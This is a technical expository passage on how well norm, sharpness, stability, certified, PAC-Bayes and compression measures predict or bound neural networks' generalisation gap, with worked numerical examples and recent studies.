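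Jiang and colleagues' basic score for a measure is Kendall's τ. Each pair of networks scores +1 if the measure and the true generalisation gap rank them in the same order and −1 if not, and τ is the average over pairs. A measure can do well on τ by tracking a single training choice. For example, a measure that captured only a network's depth would have τ = 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore also calculate Ψ, which compares only networks that differ in one choice and then averages over the seven choices. The depth measure has Ψ = 0.11.

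| Measure | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| VC-dimension bound | −0.251 | −0.154 |
| Spectral-norm bound, similar to that of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Norm of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Worst-case sharpness, scaled to the size of each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| True gap with random noise of 2 points added | 0.714 | 0.487 |

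The spectral-norm bound ranked about 77% of pairs of networks in the wrong order. Its ranking was worse than chance for all seven hyperparameters, and worst for depth, where its correlation with the generalisation gap was −0.908. The bound grows with every extra layer, while deeper networks in these experiments tended to have smaller gaps. Most norms also ranked networks poorly when dropout varied, because more dropout usually reduces the gap but in these networks went with larger norms.

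Jiang and colleagues found that the best norm-based measure was the path norm, which correlated positively with the generalisation gap for each of the seven hyperparameters they varied. Sharpness measures did best overall. They define these through the largest perturbation of the weights that keeps the training error at or below 10%. They also found that the speed of optimisation, which they included partly because of the stability bounds of Hardt and colleagues, can help to predict the gap.

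These results undermine the idea that the norms in these bounds make some networks generalise better than others. They do not contradict any theorem, since bounds of 1,000 for one network and 2,000 for another can both be valid even if the second has the smaller gap. The results also cover a narrow range of cases, because all the networks fit their data and train on the same number of correctly labelled images.

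### The stricter re-test

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, argue that a theory of generalisation should predict correctly throughout the range of conditions it claims to cover, because an average can hide failures. They trained networks of varying width and depth on CIFAR-10 and the house-number data, also varying the learning rate and training-set size, and evaluated 24 measures on over 1.6 million pairs of runs.

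An environment in their study is a pair of settings that differ in one choice, such as whether the network has two layers or three. They train ten networks with each setting, which gives 100 pairs, and record how often the measure predicts the wrong direction of change in the generalisation gap. The measure's score is its highest error rate in any environment. They discard environments in which the change in the gap is too small to distinguish from random variation between runs. For width, this left 328 of about 4,000 environments.

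No measure scored better than a coin toss. For each of the 24, there was at least one environment in which it was wrong about every pair. A worst-case score over so many environments is severe, because a single failure decides it, so Dziugaite and colleagues also looked at each kind of change separately:

- **Training-set size.** Most measures correctly predicted that more data shrinks the gap. Some bounds that use Frobenius norms instead grew with the data, mainly for shallow, narrow networks, which fits the norm growth that Nagarajan and Kolter measured.
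- **Learning rate.** Norm-based measures did better than the others.
- **Depth.** Many measures failed in most environments. A few sharpness-based measures did better in some of them.
- **Width.** Every measure had a worst-case error close to 100%, partly because width hardly changed the gap in these networks.

Some of the earlier findings survived. The path norm still did well on average and the spectral measures still did badly.

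### Successors from 2025 and 2026

The path norm has since lost much of its advantage. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on between 100 and 50,000 clothing images from the FashionMNIST dataset, and made small changes to training that barely affected the test error.

| Optimiser | Learning rate | Path norm | Change as the training set grows |
|---|---|---|---|
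| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | starts at about 100,000 | falls steadily |
| Adam | 0.01 | about 0.1 | rises and falls |
| Adam | 0.001 | starts at 100,000 to 1,000,000 | falls by four orders of magnitude |

With SGD, dividing by the margin lowers the path norm by about a factor of ten. A bound proportional to the path norm over the margin, divided by √n, would be about 1,000 for 100 images, before any constants. The model in the second row has a tiny path norm but about the same test error, so a tiny path norm does not indicate a better model.

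The path norm also kept changing after the network had fitted every training image. At the same learning rate, it slowly fell with SGD and rose about a hundredfold with Adam. Adam may keep increasing the size of the network's outputs in directions that barely affect the loss. For networks whose output does not depend on the size of their weights, Zhang and Louis prove that training with a constant learning rate and weight decay is equivalent to training with an exponentially increasing learning rate and a suitable schedule of weight decay. The two runs give the same predictions at every step, but any measure that depends on the size of the weights can differ by orders of magnitude.

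*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) also finds the ranking reversed for the path norm, with τ = −0.15 when the test data came from the same distribution as the training data, compared with +0.37 in the study by Jiang and colleagues. Distance from the starting weights had τ = −0.31. A sharpness measure that adapts to the size of the weights had the highest τ, at 0.52.

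Cheng and colleagues suggest that earlier studies lost information by merging sharpness and complexity into one number. They keep the two separate and compare only pairs of networks in which one is lower on both. That network should have the smaller generalisation gap, and they count how often it does not. They tested 16 combinations of a sharpness measure and a complexity measure, and the best combinations explained the gap well across most of the architectures, optimisers and datasets they tried.

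Sharpness worked better when the researchers perturbed the weights substantially, and the usual definition, which uses infinitesimal changes, could fail. The most robust complexity measure was the size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of reference inputs, after subtracting the average over classes. Unlike weight norms, this size is the same for any two sets of weights that give the same function. None of the 16 combinations is itself a generalisation bound, and even the best left some settings unexplained.

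### Why measured stability is not a guarantee

Hardt and colleagues also estimated stability directly by measuring the distance between the weights of paired networks. Turning that distance into a bound would require the steepest slope of the loss over all the weights the networks might have. With the slope of 79 that Kuzborskij and Lampert estimated for their MNIST network, a distance of 0.01 would allow the loss to change by up to 0.79. The true maximum slope could be higher, because training visits only a few of the possible weights.

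Comparing losses instead of weights removes the need to know how steeply the loss changes with the weights, but other gaps in the evidence remain. Uniform stability covers every possible dataset and every replacement of a training example, while experiments such as Tuci and colleagues' measurements test only some of them.

Weaker definitions are also hard to check. Suppose the hospital only wants to know whether its learner is stable on at least 95% of samples of 10,000 records. If it treats the learner as a black box, it could test it on many independent samples. A learner that is unstable on 5% of samples passes 58 tests in a row with probability 0.051, and 59 with probability 0.048, so the hospital would need 59 samples, or about 590,000 records, to rule this out with 95% confidence. Resampling its own 10,000 records cannot reveal an instability triggered only by a type of patient missing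 from them.

Estimated bounds can also be too small. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, calculated a numerical version of Kuzborskij and Lampert's bound for a small network on synthetic data, and it was consistently below the actual generalisation gap. This does not contradict the theorem, because estimated constants do not satisfy its conditions.

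### Enclosing every model that training could reach

Instead of estimating, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker use a calculation that provably covers every possible replacement of k training examples. The method, Abstract Gradient Training, comes from formal verification and tracks an interval for each weight rather than a single value. After each training step, the interval contains the value the weight would have had under any such replacement.

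The calculation uses interval arithmetic. If a weight lies between 0.4 and 0.5 and its input lies between 1 and 2, their product lies between 0.4 and 1. Repeating this through the whole network gives an interval for each gradient and then for each updated weight. Replaced examples could have very large gradients, so the experiments clip every gradient. With a clipping limit of 0.1, a learning rate of 0.05 and 500 examples in each step, one replaced example directly changes any weight by at most 0.05 × 0.2/500 = 0.00002 per step. The intervals also widen because the gradients of the shared examples are now uncertain.

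After training, the same arithmetic gives an interval for the loss at any test point. The width of this interval bounds how much replacing k examples could have changed that loss. The argument does not require the loss to be convex or smooth. Clipping keeps the intervals finite even when k = n, so that every example may change. With the settings above, every weight is within 1 of its starting value after 200 steps. This bound on the weights also gives a certified loss range M.

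So far, the result concerns only datasets close to the one in hand, while a bound on the expected gap has to cover every dataset that D could produce. Let U_k be a certified limit on the effect of replacing one example in any dataset that differs from the observed one in at most k places. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker combine these limits into one number,

B = max_k U_k e^(−βk),

which discounts datasets that are further away. If every U_k were exact, replacing one example would change ln B by at most β. McDiarmid's inequality then shows that ln B is close to its average over samples, and so, with probability at least 1 − δ over the observed sample,

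expected gap ≤ B · exp(β√(n ln(1/δ)/2) + nβ²/8).

The bound remains valid when the certified limits are larger than the exact ones, because they only increase the right-hand side. For β = 1/√n and δ = 0.05, the exponential factor is 3.9 for every n. If a classical proof gives the same stability for every dataset, the method loosens the bound by only this factor. If the certified limits instead grow in proportion to k + 1, the final bound with 500 examples is about 33 times the limit for a single replacement, and it shrinks only as 1/√n.

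A valid bound needs U_k for only a few values of k, because the intervals for 100 replacements also cover any smaller number. Calculating U_k for more values makes the bound tighter, but doing so for every k would take a lot of computation. With 100 values of k, a training set of 500 and 100 steps, the calculation took between 2 and 3.5 seconds.

### From crescents to language models

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker tested the method on small classifiers, most of them with one hidden layer of 16 units:

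| Task | Input to the classifier | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Two interlocking crescents of points | two coordinates | 25 to 3,200 |
| Odd or even digit (MNIST) | 50 summary features per image | 500 |
| Animal or object (ImageNet) | features from a frozen ResNet-18 | 500 |
| Hate speech or not (Twitter) | features from a frozen language model | 500 |

The last task used three language models, Gemma-4-E2B, Qwen-3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The bound covers the training of the classifier on top (the classification head), but not the training of the language model itself.

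The certified bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than the other sound bounds, which use worst-case constants in the theorem of Hardt and colleagues. They were about as tight as bounds computed from numerical estimates of those constants, but the estimated bounds are not guaranteed to hold. The certified bounds also remain valid at large learning rates, whereas the convex theorem of Hardt and colleagues requires steps of at most 2/s. Lower clipping limits gave tighter bounds.

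The bounds became looser as the ImageNet classifier grew from one hidden layer to five. Interval arithmetic treats quantities as unrelated even when they depend on the same weights. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, it gives an interval from −1 to 1 for x − x, which is always 0. Such errors accumulate with every layer and every training step. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker say that the bounds can become vacuous for deep networks or long training, although larger batches help and there are exact methods that need more computation.

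Outside the two-dimensional task, the bound also includes a margin of error, because the method estimates the average width of the loss intervals from validation examples. With 500 validation texts and 100 values of k, that margin alone makes the final bound at least about 0.15M. An untrained two-class classifier has a loss of 0.69, so the bound is useless if M is above about 4.6. The same 500 texts, used as an ordinary held-out set, would estimate the classifier's error rate to within 5.5 percentage points.

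The held-out estimate applies to one finished model, while the certified bound applies to the gap averaged over all training samples, so neither replaces the other. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker also bound the gap on the observed sample, but with a much larger factor. With 500 examples and 95% confidence, this second bound multiplies the widest loss interval, calculated with every example replaced, by 56.

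Certification is useful even for classifiers this small. The MNIST classifier has about 850 parameters. Stored at 32-bit precision, it belongs to a finite class for which the counting bound with 500 examples is 4.3, which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds limit the information that training puts into the model. They apply to a randomised classifier, which draws fresh weights from a distribution Q for each prediction. The user fixes another distribution P before seeing the data. For zero-one loss and any number t > 0 chosen in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

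average risk under Q ≤ average training risk under Q + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/t + t/(8n).

KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far Q is from P. If Q and P are Gaussians centred at w and 0, both with standard deviation σ in every direction, it equals ‖w‖²/(2σ²). A large σ makes this term small, but the training risk under Q is low only if the network still fits the training data after large random changes to its weights. The bound therefore combines the norm with sharpness, two quantities that Cheng and colleagues measure separately.

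The hospital can compare this with Rademacher complexity on its linear classifier. Suppose that ‖w‖ = 5, every input has length at most 1, every training patient has a margin of at least 1, and n = 10,000. When random noise with σ = 0.4 is added to the weights, the classifier misdiagnoses each training patient with probability at most 0.006. The divergence is 78, and t = 2,500 gives a bound of 0.070 at 95% confidence. With the radius fixed in advance at 5, the Rademacher bound is 0.1 + 0.012 = 0.112.

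The two numbers apply to different classifiers. The smaller one is for a classifier that randomises every diagnosis. If w misdiagnoses a patient, at least half of the random versions do too, so the error rate of w is at most twice that of the randomised classifier, which gives a bound of 0.14. After this correction, the Rademacher bound is the tighter of the two.

For smooth losses, Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, replace the factor of 2 with an exact term. For each example, they take the difference between the loss at the average weights w and the average loss under Q. The exact term is the generalisation gap of these differences. They bound it for all Q at once using the Rademacher complexity of the class of differences, which is small when the loss is nearly flat around w. All the added terms vanish as n grows. A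 convex loss needs no such step, because its value at w is never above its average under Q, but the losses of ordinary networks are not convex in the weights.

### Non-vacuous bounds for networks

PAC-Bayes bounds have produced some of the few informative guarantees for neural networks. Dziugaite and Roy obtained such guarantees in 2017 by searching for the distribution Q that gives the smallest bound. The resulting classifier is randomised and differs from the network that ordinary training produced.

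Zhang and Louis favour a version that works with functions instead of weights. Let p be the probability that a network with random weights fits all the training labels. If P is the distribution of random networks and Q is the same distribution restricted to those that fit, then KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/p) and the training risk is 0. With the best t, the bound is about √(ln(1/p)/(2n)).

This quantity depends on whether the labels are random. If the labels of a two-class problem are coin tosses, a random network matches all n of them with probability 2^(−n) on average. The divergence is then typically at least about n ln 2, which gives a bound of about 0.59, above the 0.5 error rate of guessing. If the labels follow a pattern that random networks often produce, this probability is much larger and the bound is smaller.

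Zhang and Louis calculated the bound for ResNet-50 on 10,000 FashionMNIST images sorted into two classes. It was non-vacuous and rose smoothly as they corrupted more labels. It also ranked MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 in the right order of difficulty. A PAC-Bayes measure that used the trained weights gave almost the same value for all three datasets.

Despite its success, the function-based bound approximates the network by a Gaussian process, a standard model of very wide random networks, and ignores how SGD or Adam affects which of the networks that fit the training data is found. It therefore cannot explain why one training method generalises better than another, and it does not cover what networks learn by adapting their internal features to the data.

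### Compression, and the scale of language models

A compression bound uses the length of a description of the trained model. If a code fixed in advance can describe the model in b bits, the finite-class argument, with shorter descriptions given more of the failure probability, limits the gap to

√((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

Zhang and Louis credit Lotfi and colleagues (2022) with the tightest such bounds for image networks, which combine PAC-Bayes and compression. They add that both the training-error and complexity parts of these bounds can behave poorly when training changes slightly.

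A language model with a billion 16-bit weights has a b of 16 billion bits. For the bound to limit the gap in next-word error to 10 percentage points, training would need about 550 billion independent examples. If the model could be compressed to 1% of that size without changing its predictions, about 5.5 billion would be enough. Because the words within a document depend on each other, an example here is a whole document or one word taken from each. If compression changes the predictions, the bound based on the smaller size covers only the compressed model.
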